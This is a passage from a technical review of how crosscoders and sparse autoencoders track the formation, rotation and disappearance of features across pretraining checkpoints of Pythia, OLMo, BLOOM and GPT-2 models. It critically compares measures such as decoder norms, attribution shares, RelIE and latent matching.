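The rotating latent's change shows up in its low cosine but not in its norms. The model now writes the feature in a completely different direction, so any later layer that relies on it has to read it differently. The emerging latent also has a low cosine, but its vector at A is so short that the cosine is almost no evidence of rotation.

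Changing the lifetime threshold changes the history of the other two latents:

| Threshold | Emerging latent | Fading latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | appears at B | never vanishes |
| 0.2 | appears at B | gone by D |
| 0.3 | appears at C | gone by D |
| 0.4 | appears at C | gone by C |

If checkpoints B and C were Pythia's steps 1,000 and 34,000, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 would put the emerging latent's first appearance 33,000 steps, or 69 billion tokens, earlier. Anyone who reports when a feature formed should give the norm curve or repeat the count at several thresholds.

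Comparing neighbouring checkpoints in pairs raises a similar problem. The emerging latent's relative norm is 0.83 from A to B and 0.76 from B to C, so a threshold of 0.7 would classify it as new both times. The fading latent's relative norm is 0.41 and then 0.33, so it would be classified as shared both times, even though it had lost 65% of its norm by C.

### Shares among several models

The relative decoder norm compares two checkpoints. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared three models by dividing each model's decoder norm by the sum over all three, which they called the model attribution score. The models were a base model and two copies they had trained further on the same data, one to imitate worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outcomes. Two pairwise crosscoders could not show whether both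 copies had acquired the same new feature, because the latents of separate dictionaries don't correspond.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, adapted the score to models of different widths. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token, and training moves the student towards the teacher's predictions. Each crosscoder covered the student before training, the student after it, and the teacher. A latent's share in model m is:

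```
share(m) = [‖d(m)‖₁ / √w(m)] / Σ_k [‖d(k)‖₁ / √w(k)]
```

Here w(m) is the number of dimensions in the model's activations, k runs over all the models, and ‖d(m)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the decoder vector's entries. For vectors of the same Euclidean length, that sum tends to grow with the square root of the width. Two of the teachers had 3,584 dimensions and the student had 1,536. Without the correction, a latent equally strong in all three models would typically give one of those teachers a share of about 0.43 instead of 0.33.

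If M models share a latent evenly, each has a share of 1/M. Yu and colleagues say a model dominates a latent if its share exceeds 0.5. By this rule, the trained student dominated no latents in any of three settings, while the two wider teachers dominated 42 and 30 of 32,768 latents. The student's share of those latents was 0.19 both before and after training, so there was no sign that it acquired the teacher's own features.

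The dominance rule works poorly for a long series of checkpoints. A latent that appears in the last 8 of 32 checkpoints and stays equally strong has a share of only 0.125 in each, so no checkpoint dominates it. The emerging latent in the example above reaches only 0.48 at D. Adding up a latent's shares across all late checkpoints would work better. Summing absolute values also means that a latent's share can change when its vector only rotates. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, but their absolute values sum to 1 and 1.4. Using the ordinary length avoids this, and checkpoints of one run need no correction for width.

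### Does the decoder norm track presence?

Ge and colleagues used probes to check their interpretation of decoder norms. They took a crosscoder with 6,144 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, and recorded the tokens on which each latent fired. For every latent and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to predict, from that checkpoint's activation alone, whether the latent would fire. If the feature is present at the checkpoint, the probe's error should be low. Over 100 million tokens, the correlation between a latent's probe error and its decoder norm averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across latents.

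This strong relationship implies that differences in decoder norm account for a little over three-quarters of the variation in probe error, on average. Each probe uses activations from only one checkpoint, whereas the crosscoder combines all of them, so the two measures could have disagreed. For example, the crosscoder could have learned a long decoder vector at an early checkpoint for a feature that only later activations contained, and the probe at that early checkpoint would then have failed.

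But the labels came from the crosscoder, so the probe only learns to predict when the latent fires. If a latent fires on both plural nouns and line breaks, its probe error can still follow its norm perfectly. The test therefore supports using the norm to measure how well a checkpoint represents the latent, but it doesn't show whether the latent matches a real feature. A more independent test would use labels from outside the crosscoder. For example, one could mark plural nouns in a text by hand, train a probe on each checkpoint to detect them, and check whether its error falls when the norm of the supposed plural-noun latent rises.

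### When a checkpoint activates a feature

A feature can keep the same strength and direction across checkpoints but start to activate on different tokens. Decoder norms don't capture this change. The latent's activation on a token doesn't show it directly either, because the crosscoder computes that activation from all the checkpoints together. For example, the shared latent may fire on a plural noun even if the feature is active there only in the later checkpoint.

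Yu and colleagues explain why giving the encoder one checkpoint's activation and leaving the other inputs empty does not solve the problem for very similar models. Suppose two checkpoints produce the same activation h on every token, and a latent's two encoders each multiply it by a number. Multipliers of 1 and 1 give a total of 2h, and so do 3 and −1. Training therefore does not favor either pair, but the first checkpoint alone would give h with one pair and 3h with the other. In the distillation experiments, the student's activations before and after training differed by only 7% to 12% of their length. When Yu and colleagues fed in the student alone, the part of the result that training had left undetermined was at least as large as the rest.

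Their solution, the swap readout, feeds the same checkpoint's activation into both student inputs and keeps the teacher's activation fixed. In the toy case, both pairs of multipliers then give 2h. Comparing the result with a second run that uses the other checkpoint's activation shows which latents start or stop firing because the student changed. More than 98% of the frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20%. But in one setting, a latent for the word "Wait", which models often write when they start to reconsider their reasoning, fired 35% less often after training. The attribution shares were almost the same for both students.

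The swap readout works here because each latent has nearly the same direction in both students. Between distant pretraining checkpoints, a latent may have rotated by 90 degrees, and the encoder for one checkpoint would then read the wrong direction at the other. The swap readout is probably reliable only for neighbouring checkpoints late in training.

### Removing a latent

Firing shows that a checkpoint activates a feature, but not that later layers respond. To test this, researchers ablate the latent: they set its strength to zero, let the model continue from the altered activation, and measure how its predictions change. Bayazit and colleagues do this with grammar tasks in which one next word is correct and another is wrong, such as "have" and "has" after "The octopi". Their score and the indirect effect of a latent are:

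```
m  = log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word)
IE = m after ablation − m before ablation
```

If the model gives "have" a probability of 0.30 and "has" 0.10, m is −1.10. If ablating a latent changes these probabilities to 0.24 and 0.16, m rises to −0.41, and the latent's indirect effect is 0.69. The positive value means that the latent helped the model favor "have" over "has". "Have" is still more probable after the ablation, so the latent affected the probabilities on this sentence but did not determine which verb the model favored.

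Ablating all 16,384 latents of a dictionary one at a time would take far too many runs. The gradient of the score m gives an estimate for every latent at once, but it measures the response to tiny changes and can be wrong about large ones. Suppose a latent has strength 3, and m falls by 1 as the strength rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Ablating the latent, which sets its strength to 0, would raise m by 1. But the gradient at strength 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

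Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the ablated and the actual strength. Bayazit et al. and Ge et al. both use ten points. In the example, these are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The slope is −1 at the four points below 1 and zero at the other six, so the average is −0.4. Multiplying by the change in strength, −3, gives an estimated effect of 1.2, close to the true value of 1.

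Ge and colleagues often use a second sentence as the baseline instead of zero. For subject–verb agreement, they swap a singular subject for a plural one and multiply the gradient by the difference in the latent's strength between the two sentences. Latents that fire equally on both get a score of zero, even if they are necessary for predicting any verb at all. Zero ablation would include them, so the two methods can rank the latents in the same dictionary differently.

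To compare checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues turn the estimated effects into the relative indirect effect, or RelIE:

```
RelIE = |IE(late)| / (|IE(early)| + |IE(late)|)
```

For three checkpoints, they divide each absolute effect by the sum of all three. On the grammar tasks, latent 3852 of Pythia-1B, which detects "man", has values of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The model apparently relied on this latent at the first and last checkpoints but hardly at all at 4 billion tokens. The model may still have represented the feature then, which can be checked with the decoder norm.

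RelIE discards the size and sign of the effects. Effects of 0.001 and 0.002 give the same value as effects of 1 and 2, which is why Bayazit and colleagues first select the latents with the largest effects. A latent that helps by 0.4 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.4 at the next has a RelIE of 0.5 and would be classed as shared even though its role had reversed, so the separate effects are worth reporting alongside the ratio. RelIE also applies only to the task used to compute it, so a latent with no effect on verb agreement may still be essential for closing quotation marks.

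### How well RelIE agrees with ablation

Bayazit and colleagues tested RelIE by ablating the ten most important latents for each grammar task, one at a time. For each pair of checkpoints, they divided the ablation effect at the later checkpoint by the effect at the earlier one. They compared this ratio with RelIE and with the relative decoder norm using Spearman correlation, which depends only on rankings.

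| Checkpoints | Relative decoder norm | RelIE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, 128M and 1B | 0.710 | 0.957 |
| Pythia-1B, 1B and 4B | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia-1B, 4B and 286B | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| Pythia-1B, average | 0.787 | 0.945 |
| OLMo-1B, 2B and 4B | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo-1B, 4B and 33B | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo-1B, 33B and 3,048B | 0.797 | 0.932 |
| OLMo-1B, average | 0.888 | 0.939 |

RelIE did better in all twelve Pythia comparisons (four tasks at three pairs of checkpoints) and in eight of the twelve for OLMo. The decoder norm's lowest correlation was 0.316, on one Pythia task between 128 million and 1 billion tokens. The individual correlations are noisy because each ranking has only ten latents. The OLMo averages in the table are the means of the individual correlations. Bayazit and colleagues print averages of 0.843 and 0.952, which don't match their own figures.

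The 0.945 correlation is weaker support for RelIE than it looks. Integrated gradients approximate ablation, and RelIE ranks latents in the same order as the ratio of their estimated effects. If the approximation were perfect, the correlation would be 1, whatever the latents represented. The result shows that integrated gradients can replace ablation, which takes more compute, at least for latents with large effects. Because both methods use the same dictionary, their agreement can't show that the latents are the right units.

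The correlation of 0.787 is arguably more informative, because the relative decoder norm is computed without any information about verbs or grammar, yet it roughly indicates at which checkpoint a latent matters more for the task. For any particular latent, the norm is still a poor substitute for an ablation, especially when the checkpoints are far apart in training.

### From a task score to behaviour

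A shift in the probabilities of two words is still a narrow kind of behaviour. Ge and colleagues also ablated latents in groups. On agreement and on a task that requires copying earlier text, removing a few dozen top-ranked latents consistently disrupted performance, and keeping only those latents restored it. Random latents, which they tested in one agreement example, had far less effect. In a harder task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top latents also seriously damaged performance on this task, but keeping only those latents didn't restore the original performance, so the model evidently also needed latents that the ranking had missed.

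Other researchers use attribution to shortlist latents, then intervene on them. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) describes a crosscoder trained on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and its base model. The researchers used attribution to select latents that strongly affected the word "wait", then steered the model by changing the strength of those latents to see how its reasoning responded.

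Shi and colleagues took questions that the model trained by reinforcement learning answered correctly and its base model did not, and selected the latents that were more active in the trained model on every task. Disabling these latents made the trained model worse, and amplifying them improved the base model. These interventions are better evidence than the selection, which relied on passing each model's activations through its own encoder, a method Yu and colleagues found unreliable for near-identical models.

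Yu and colleagues also tested whole answers. Before distillation, they gave some students a short warm-up, in which the students learned to imitate the teacher's solutions. They used the swap readout to measure how the warm-up changed latent strengths. Adding this change to the activations of a student without the warm-up raised its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 18.6% to 21.3%. The student with the warm-up scored 21.9%, and subtracting the change from its activations lowered its accuracy to 19.2%. When they assigned the same changes to the wrong latents, adding them lowered the first student's accuracy to 15.9% and subtracting them raised the second's to 23.4%, so the benefit depended on which latents changed. The benchmarks contain only 100 problems in total, and the 95% interval for the 2.7-point gain runs from 0.5 to 6.0. Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark,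 where accuracy rose from 37.8% to 45.6%.

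## What crosscoders have found in pretraining runs

Ge and colleagues used 32-checkpoint crosscoders and found that most latents in Pythia's middle layers either exist before training starts or begin to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through the run. Bayazit and colleagues compared fewer checkpoints but labelled latents that matter for one grammatical skill. In their models, early latents tend to respond to particular words or word endings, while later ones more often respond to whole classes of words. This second result is less secure because it depends on a few dozen latents per model, many of them unlabelled.

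### Latents that exist before training

Ge and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents from each of two crosscoders, one for Pythia-160M and one for Pythia-6.9B. One group of latents already has substantial norms at step 0, when the model's weights are still random. These norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then decline gradually over the rest of training. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most latents belong to this group. Ge and colleagues also inspected latents of this kind in a GPT-2 model by hand and found that they carried information about individual tokens.

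A network can have features that people can name at step 0, before it has learned anything. Even a random network gives each token its own fixed vector, and its random layers transform that vector in the same way every time. A latent can therefore pick out "man" or a line break simply because the inputs differ.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured how readable such latents are. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights, including Pythia's own step-0 checkpoints. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of when the latent fires, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activate the latent. In many settings, it scored about as well on the random networks as on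 the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so a word had a different vector each time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance.

A readable latent at step 0, or a latent for a single word at step 64, is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything. But latents in random networks fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained models become less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score for explanations doesn't prove that the dictionary has found something the model learned, but they don't conclude that dictionaries trained on real models are uninformative.

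A crosscoder that includes step 0 partly addresses this objection, because it compares later checkpoints with the random network. If a latent has a long decoder vector at step 5,000 and almost none at step 0, the random weights alone don't explain it. Ge and colleagues can make this comparison, but Bayazit and colleagues can't, because the earliest Pythia checkpoint in their crosscoders is step 64.

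Leaving out the first checkpoints can also hide nearly all the fading latents. In the crosscoder that He and colleagues fitted to Pythia-1B's unembedding weights, 24% of the latents peaked early and then decayed. When they fitted a crosscoder only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share was 0.02%.

### The wave near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues call the second group emergent. These latents start with norms close to zero, begin to grow around step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens), and peak at very different times. Some form gradually and others abruptly, and a few appear only late in training. Earlier researchers had proposed that loss curves are made up of many small, sudden changes, and Ge and colleagues asked whether each change might correspond to an individual feature forming. The mixture of gradual and abrupt growth suggests that this could be true of only some features.

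The wave also appeared in two more Pythia-160M models trained from different random seeds, and it remained when Ge and colleagues trained the crosscoder on educational web pages or on only 16 of the 32 checkpoints. The most useful replication used Stanford's GPT-2 model, because its training recipe differs from Pythia's. New latents began to rise around step 1,000 there too.

Ge and colleagues also report that features change direction around step 1,000. They projected each latent's decoder vector at one checkpoint onto its vector at every other checkpoint and averaged the results. Vectors from before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to vectors from after it. The directions then rotated slowly, and at the final checkpoint they were still clearly similar to those just after step 1,000.

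Part of the apparent turn may just be new features forming, because the average includes emergent latents, whose vectors are too short before step 1,000 for their direction to mean much. A cleaner test would use only the latents that exist from step 0, whose vectors are long both before and after the turn. The slow rotation afterwards is easier to trust because the vectors are long by then.

Bayazit and colleagues also found evidence of a large change without using a dictionary, by comparing Pythia-1B's middle-layer activations on the same grammar sentences across checkpoints. The activations changed markedly between steps 64 and 2,000 (128 million and 4 billion tokens). Earlier checkpoints all looked nearly random.

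### How long new latents last

Ge and colleagues report that most emergent latents, once formed, persist for more than 60% of the checkpoints. If that means 60% of all 32, most emergent latents are present at 20 or more checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints fall at step 1,000 or later, so the typical emergent latent would form in the first wave and last almost to the end of training.

Some features may last longer than the latents that represent them. In their largest Pythia-160M dictionary, Ge and colleagues found three latents, numbered 66688, 53542 and 42307, that all fire on long passages of repeated text. Each covers a different, unbroken stretch of training and appears and disappears abruptly. Someone who looked at only one would conclude that the model had gained a feature and then lost it.

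Ge and colleagues tested whether dictionary size was responsible by searching crosscoders with 6,144 to 98,304 latents for decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to this concept. After step 2,000, nearly every checkpoint had exactly one such latent active, regardless of dictionary size. But larger dictionaries split the training run among more such latents. They suspect that in these rare cases the feature's activation pattern changes subtly during training, which leads the crosscoder to assign it a new latent.

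### Do simpler features come first?

Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label 100 emergent latents and rate the complexity of each from 1 (a single specific word) to 5 (a theme that unites diverse contexts). Latents whose norms peaked later in training tended to get higher complexity ratings, with a correlation of 0.309 (p = 0.002).

More complex features probably tend to peak somewhat later in training, but the relationship is weak. Across 100 latents, the correlation between when a latent peaks and how complex it is was 0.309, with a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.48. Peak time therefore accounts for less than 10% of the variation in complexity.

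Ge and colleagues also looked for three specific types of latent in Pythia-6.9B, using simple rules:

| Type | Rule, applied to the 20 passages with the strongest activations | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The token before the active one is usually the same (above 80%), while the active token itself varies | Around steps 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Induction | Fires when a pair of tokens recurs, but not on its first occurrence | Mostly steps 10,000 to 100,000 |
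| Context-sensitive | Fires more than 4,000 times in these passages, but not everywhere in ordinary text | Mostly steps 10,000 to 100,000 |

The order of the first two makes sense. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. A model can predict "Lovelace" by finding an earlier token that came right after "Ada". This requires information about what preceded each token, which previous-token features supply.

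The late date for induction is more puzzling. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues found that induction heads, the attention components that do this copying, form roughly 1% to 2% of the way through training in large models. For Pythia that would be about steps 1,400 to 2,900, well before most of the induction latents appear. Temporal splitting could explain some of the gap, since a late latent may continue a feature that an earlier latent represented. But the example of splitting comes from the 160M model, and Ge and colleagues don't report whether splitting affects these latents in the 6.9B model.

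### One task followed through training

The clearest link between latents and an ability comes from subject–verb agreement. In "The teachers near the desk are", Pythia-160M has to match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Ge and colleagues used 1,000 sentences to estimate how much each latent contributed to predicting the correct verb at every checkpoint.

Two latents for plural nouns form first, one of which, 47045, specialises in plural subjects. Latents that recognise the phrase between subject and verb form later. Latent 68813 marks such phrases along with compound subjects, while 50159 and the more accurate 69636 fire where the phrase ends. Each of these three phrase latents is the largest contributor at some stage, so the same ability depends on different latents at different points in training.

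Ge and colleagues interpret the succession as the model replacing parts of its mechanism with better ones, which fits the greater accuracy of latent 69636. The two end-of-phrase latents might instead be one feature that the dictionary split over time. Comparing their decoder directions at neighbouring checkpoints would help distinguish the two explanations.

### A statistical phase and a feature-learning phase

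The loss falls steeply before step 1,000, when few new latents have formed. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns coarse statistics about how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. They estimated both sets of frequencies from 10 million tokens and measured the divergence of the model's predictions from each. Both divergences quickly fell to low values. In the same period, the training loss approached the lowest value a model could reach knowing only these frequencies.

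They call this the statistical learning phase. The emergent latents form in the feature-learning phase that follows, when the model can reduce the loss further only by using more of the context.

Their second piece of evidence is a measure of how much room each latent has to itself:

```
D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (d̂_i · d_j)²
```

Here d_i is latent i's decoder vector at one checkpoint, d̂_i is the same vector scaled to length 1, and j runs over all latents, including i. If no other latent overlaps with latent i, D_i is 1. Three unit vectors spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane each have a D_i of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds. These values sum to 2, the dimension of the plane. If all three vectors pointed the same way, each would have a D_i of one-third, and the sum would be 1.

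In both Pythia models, the total dimensionality of all latents first fell and then rose around the turning point. In the largest Pythia-160M dictionary, it ended at about 70% of the 768 available dimensions. Ge and colleagues interpret the fall as the original latents being squeezed together to make room for new ones.

The two phases describe Pythia's early training reasonably well, but the boundary between them is probably less sharp than their names suggest. The divergences and the latents change at about the same time, which doesn't show that the first process has to finish before the second can start. He and colleagues also found that by step 512, probes could classify subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's last-layer activations, so the model had learned at least one grammatical distinction slightly before the main wave.

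### From word endings to word classes

Bayazit and colleagues first measured accuracy on agreement sentences from BLiMP, a set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The model learned agreement with irregular plurals such as "octopi" by about 1 billion tokens, and agreement across a distracting clause by 4 billion.

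For each checkpoint, annotators labelled the ten latents with the largest effect on the task. They didn't see at which checkpoint a latent mattered most, so the labels can't simply reflect what they expected to find.

The labelled latents specific to the 128M-token checkpoint respond to the endings "-ese" and "-ara". At 1B tokens, some latents respond to "man", "woman" and words ending in "-ists" or "-ans". By 4B tokens, some respond to regular plural nouns in general or to plural nouns for people. Among the latents specific to the final checkpoint, one detects prepositions and another detects nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance". A separate crosscoder comparing only the 4B and 286B checkpoints also produced a preposition latent specific to 286B, so the preposition example doesn't depend on a single crosscoder.

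But the shift towards grammar looks weaker when one counts all the latents specific to each model's final checkpoint. These are the labels that Bayazit and colleagues give in their three-checkpoint comparisons, with the English agreement task for BLOOM:

| Label | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B | BLOOM-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classes or kinds of noun | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Names, or punctuation after names | 3 | 1 | 0 |
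| Line breaks, brackets or other punctuation | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| No label | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 10 |

In Pythia, a third of the late latents are for word classes or kinds of noun. In OLMo, three of the seven detect line breaks. One OLMo latent, for nouns formed from verbs, is specific to the earliest checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, whereas the similar latent in Pythia matters mostly at the end. But OLMo's latents for noun phrases and for plural nouns that describe people matter at 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens and hardly at all at 4 billion. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that OLMo seems to keep more of its surface-level detectors.

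The early latents for single words also have the problem that Heap and colleagues raised, because a latent for "man" can exist without training. Its effect on the verb does require training, and Bayazit and colleagues measured that effect directly. Their evidence therefore supports a change in what the model uses more strongly than a change in what it represents.

### Change after accuracy levels off

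Pythia-1B's accuracy on BLiMP agreement hardly changes after 4 billion tokens, but the latents behind it change more. For each part of the task, Bayazit and colleagues plotted up to 100 of the most important latents according to when they mattered. The most important ones were mainly shared between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but each checkpoint also had its own clusters. In the shorter, labelled list, only one of 24 latents is in the group shared by only these two checkpoints, so the amount of turnover depends a good deal on how many latents one counts.

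The two checkpoints are also far apart, and the crosscoder reconstructs the later one less accurately, so some of the apparent turnover may come from the dictionary. Changes in the activations themselves independently support the finding of turnover. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levels off after 33 billion tokens, but the middle-layer activations on the same sentences keep changing up to 3 trillion. Accuracy alone would not reveal these later changes, though there is no evidence in these results that they affect behaviour outside the task.

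### Merging across languages in BLOOM

Bayazit and colleagues checked whether BLOOM's latents merge across languages. They labelled the latents that affect agreement in English and French, and noted which languages appeared in the passages that activated each latent most strongly.

The evidence for merging is strongest very early in training. Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens. Of the six latents specific to the earlier checkpoint, five each responded to only one language, including one that detected the French word "et". Five of the latents specific to the later checkpoint had labels, and each of those responded to at least four languages. One latent for "who" and "that" also fired on Arabic, French, Portuguese and Spanish text.

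The merging isn't complete. At 341 billion tokens, an English-only latent for "that" still affects agreement, as does one for relative pronouns in five languages. The multilingual latent is about equally important at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens, so it shows no sign of merging after 6 billion.

For the later period, Bayazit and colleagues counted how many of the ten most important latents each pair of languages shared. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, dipped at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and was clearly higher at 341 billion. They interpret the rise as shared grammar, but the latents' labels provide little support for this in English and French. Seven latents appear in both languages' lists of latents specific to 341 billion tokens. Two detect punctuation or brackets, and the other five have no label. The model may well share more of its processing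 across languages at the end of training, but nobody has shown that the shared part is grammatical.

Hindi and Arabic share fewer latents with the other languages. All 16 labelled latents in the Hindi list fire only on Hindi, and they cover things like possessive markers, verb aspect and negation. Bayazit and colleagues found that most of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from punctuation and brackets. They suggest complex agreement is one reason for the low overlap, because a Hindi verb can agree with its object as well as its subject. Hindi also has a different script from English and French, and it makes up only 2% of BLOOM's training text, compared with 15% for French. Arabic, at 5%, shares more than Hindi in one of the later comparisons, which is consistent with the amount of training data being a reason but doesn't rule out grammar or script.

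The crosscoder's training text has the same language proportions, with only about 8 million tokens of Hindi and 60 million of French, so its Hindi latents may also be less reliable.

### A crosscoder for the output weights

He and colleagues call the unembedding weights the readout, and they used their crosscoder to find out when these weights develop.

They combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how much decoder norms change and how far decoder vectors rotate, into a score that is high only where several kinds of change coincide. In all three Pythia models the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, and it peaked in that window for 20 of their 21 Pythia dictionaries. To test whether the peak could be due to chance, they recomputed the score after shifting the six measures in time relative to one another. The original peak was higher than chance would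 explain at 160M and 1B (p = 0.005) and at 6.9B (p = 0.04).

In OLMo-2-7B, the peak came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1% to 3% of the way through training, which is similar to Pythia's 0.4% to 1.1%. However, the OLMo peak was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Nearly all the latents in Pythia-6.9B persisted, while most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerged late.

The readout gains recognisable content at about the same time. He and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a word belongs to a category, such as animals, from its token's row of weights. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy over 35 categories rose from chance (0.499) at the start of training to 0.874 at the end. The probes could read all 35 categories by step 1,000.

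This affects how we use a model's answers to estimate when it acquired an ability. At step 512, Pythia-6.9B's activations already distinguished singular from plural subjects, but the model still chose verbs at chance. In Pythia-1B, replacing the readout at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.50 nats without changing the activations. Some of the sudden rise in agreement accuracy that Bayazit and colleagues used to choose their checkpoints may therefore come from the readout starting to use information that the activations already contained.

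He and colleagues also trained four small models with 31 million parameters to see what controls the timing. Raising the readout's learning rate fourfold moved the median peak of its latents from step 128 to step 64, and another fourfold increase moved it to step 32. Halving the warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, didn't move the peak. Each setting had only one run, so these results are preliminary, but they suggest that the timing depends partly on how developers configure training.

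### How far the studies agree

Step 1,000 lies between the checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues label 1B and 4B, which are steps 512 and 2,000. The various Pythia results all fall in or near this stretch:

| Change | Model | Steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement accuracy rises from chance to over 90% | Pythia-1B | 64 to 2,000 | Bayazit and colleagues |
| Probes read subject number almost perfectly | Pythia-6.9B | By 512 | He and colleagues |
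| The readout reorganises | Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B | 512 to 1,600 | He and colleagues |
| Most emergent latents start to grow | Pythia-160M and 6.9B | Around 1,000 | Ge and colleagues |

The agreement between these results is good evidence that Pythia models reorganise between roughly step 500 and step 2,000. This early change is unlikely to be an artefact of one kind of dictionary, because the three teams used different sparsity rules or different inputs, and some of the evidence doesn't involve a dictionary.

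These three results aren't independent confirmations, though, because the Pythia models share a training recipe and saw the same text in the same order. Anything peculiar to that recipe would show up in all of them. Bayazit and colleagues also chose their checkpoints because accuracy and activations changed there. Their crosscoders can show which latents differ between steps 512 and 2,000, but can't independently show that most of the change happens then.

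There is little evidence that the pattern extends beyond Pythia. It comes mainly from the GPT-2 run, where new latents also rose around step 1,000, and from OLMo-2-7B, where an inconclusive peak came at least 9,000 steps into training. If that peak is real, neither step 1,000 nor 2 billion tokens is a general threshold. Ge and colleagues also looked at the OLMo and BLOOM checkpoints, but neither series has checkpoints early enough to show the transition.

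## Other ways to match dictionaries across checkpoints

A crosscoder matches features as it trains. Researchers can instead use ordinary SAEs and link their latents by pairing those of separate SAEs after training, starting each SAE from the previous one, or fine-tuning a single SAE on different combinations of model and data. These methods are often easier to run, but they usually provide weaker evidence that two linked latents represent the same feature.

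### Pairing latents after training

Researchers can compare two checkpoints by training an SAE on each, measuring the similarity between every latent in one and every latent in the other, and pairing the most similar ones. Many use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If a pair's similarity is below a chosen threshold, both latents count as unmatched. An unmatched latent looks new if it is in the later checkpoint's SAE and lost if it is in the earlier one's.

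One common measure of similarity is decoder cosine, the cosine between the two latents' decoder vectors. Another is co-activation:

```
co-activation = mean(h_j h_k) / √(mean(h_j²) × mean(h_k²))
```

Here h_j and h_k are the activation strengths of latent j in one SAE and latent k in the other on the same tokens. Matching by decoder cosine requires a feature to keep its direction between checkpoints, while matching by co-activation requires it to keep firing on the same tokens. A crosscoder also assumes that the feature keeps firing on the same tokens.

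In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and co-firing can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. Two latents can point the same way and never fire together, or always fire together and point at right angles. The second case is a risk in pretraining, because Ge and colleagues found that directions before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to later ones. Judged by decoder cosine, almost every feature could appear to have been replaced, even if all of them survived.

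Both measures also work poorly when two SAEs divide a concept differently. Suppose the early SAE has one latent for plural nouns, while the later SAE has one for people and one for things. Together, the two later latents fire on the same tokens and at the same strengths as the early one. If each accounts for half of the early latent's squared strength, its co-activation with that latent is √(1/2), or about 0.71. An even four-way split lowers this to 0.5. One-to-one pairing makes the problem worse, because only one of the later latents can be paired with the early one and the others look new.

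Suvorikova and colleagues instead let each latent match several partners, weighting each latent by its share of the SAE's total squared strength. In one example, two SAEs trained on a tiny model from different seeds each had a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 99% of the first latent to the second, but this covered only 55% of the second. These proportions also depend on the text. They differed significantly between stories about animals and stories about families in 91 of 120 tests, although the SAEs were the same.

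### Latents that depend on the random seed

A more basic problem is that two SAEs trained on the same model still differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

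Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well when it would fire, but its closest match in another SAE fired on unrelated word fragments. Someone comparing two checkpoints could easily have mistakenly reported the Supreme Court latent as a newly learned feature.

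Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a larger test with 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They looked for latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, or in at most 5%, and found that the result depended strongly on the sparsity rule:

| Sparsity rule | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Reappear in at least 95% | Reappear in at most 5% |
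|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
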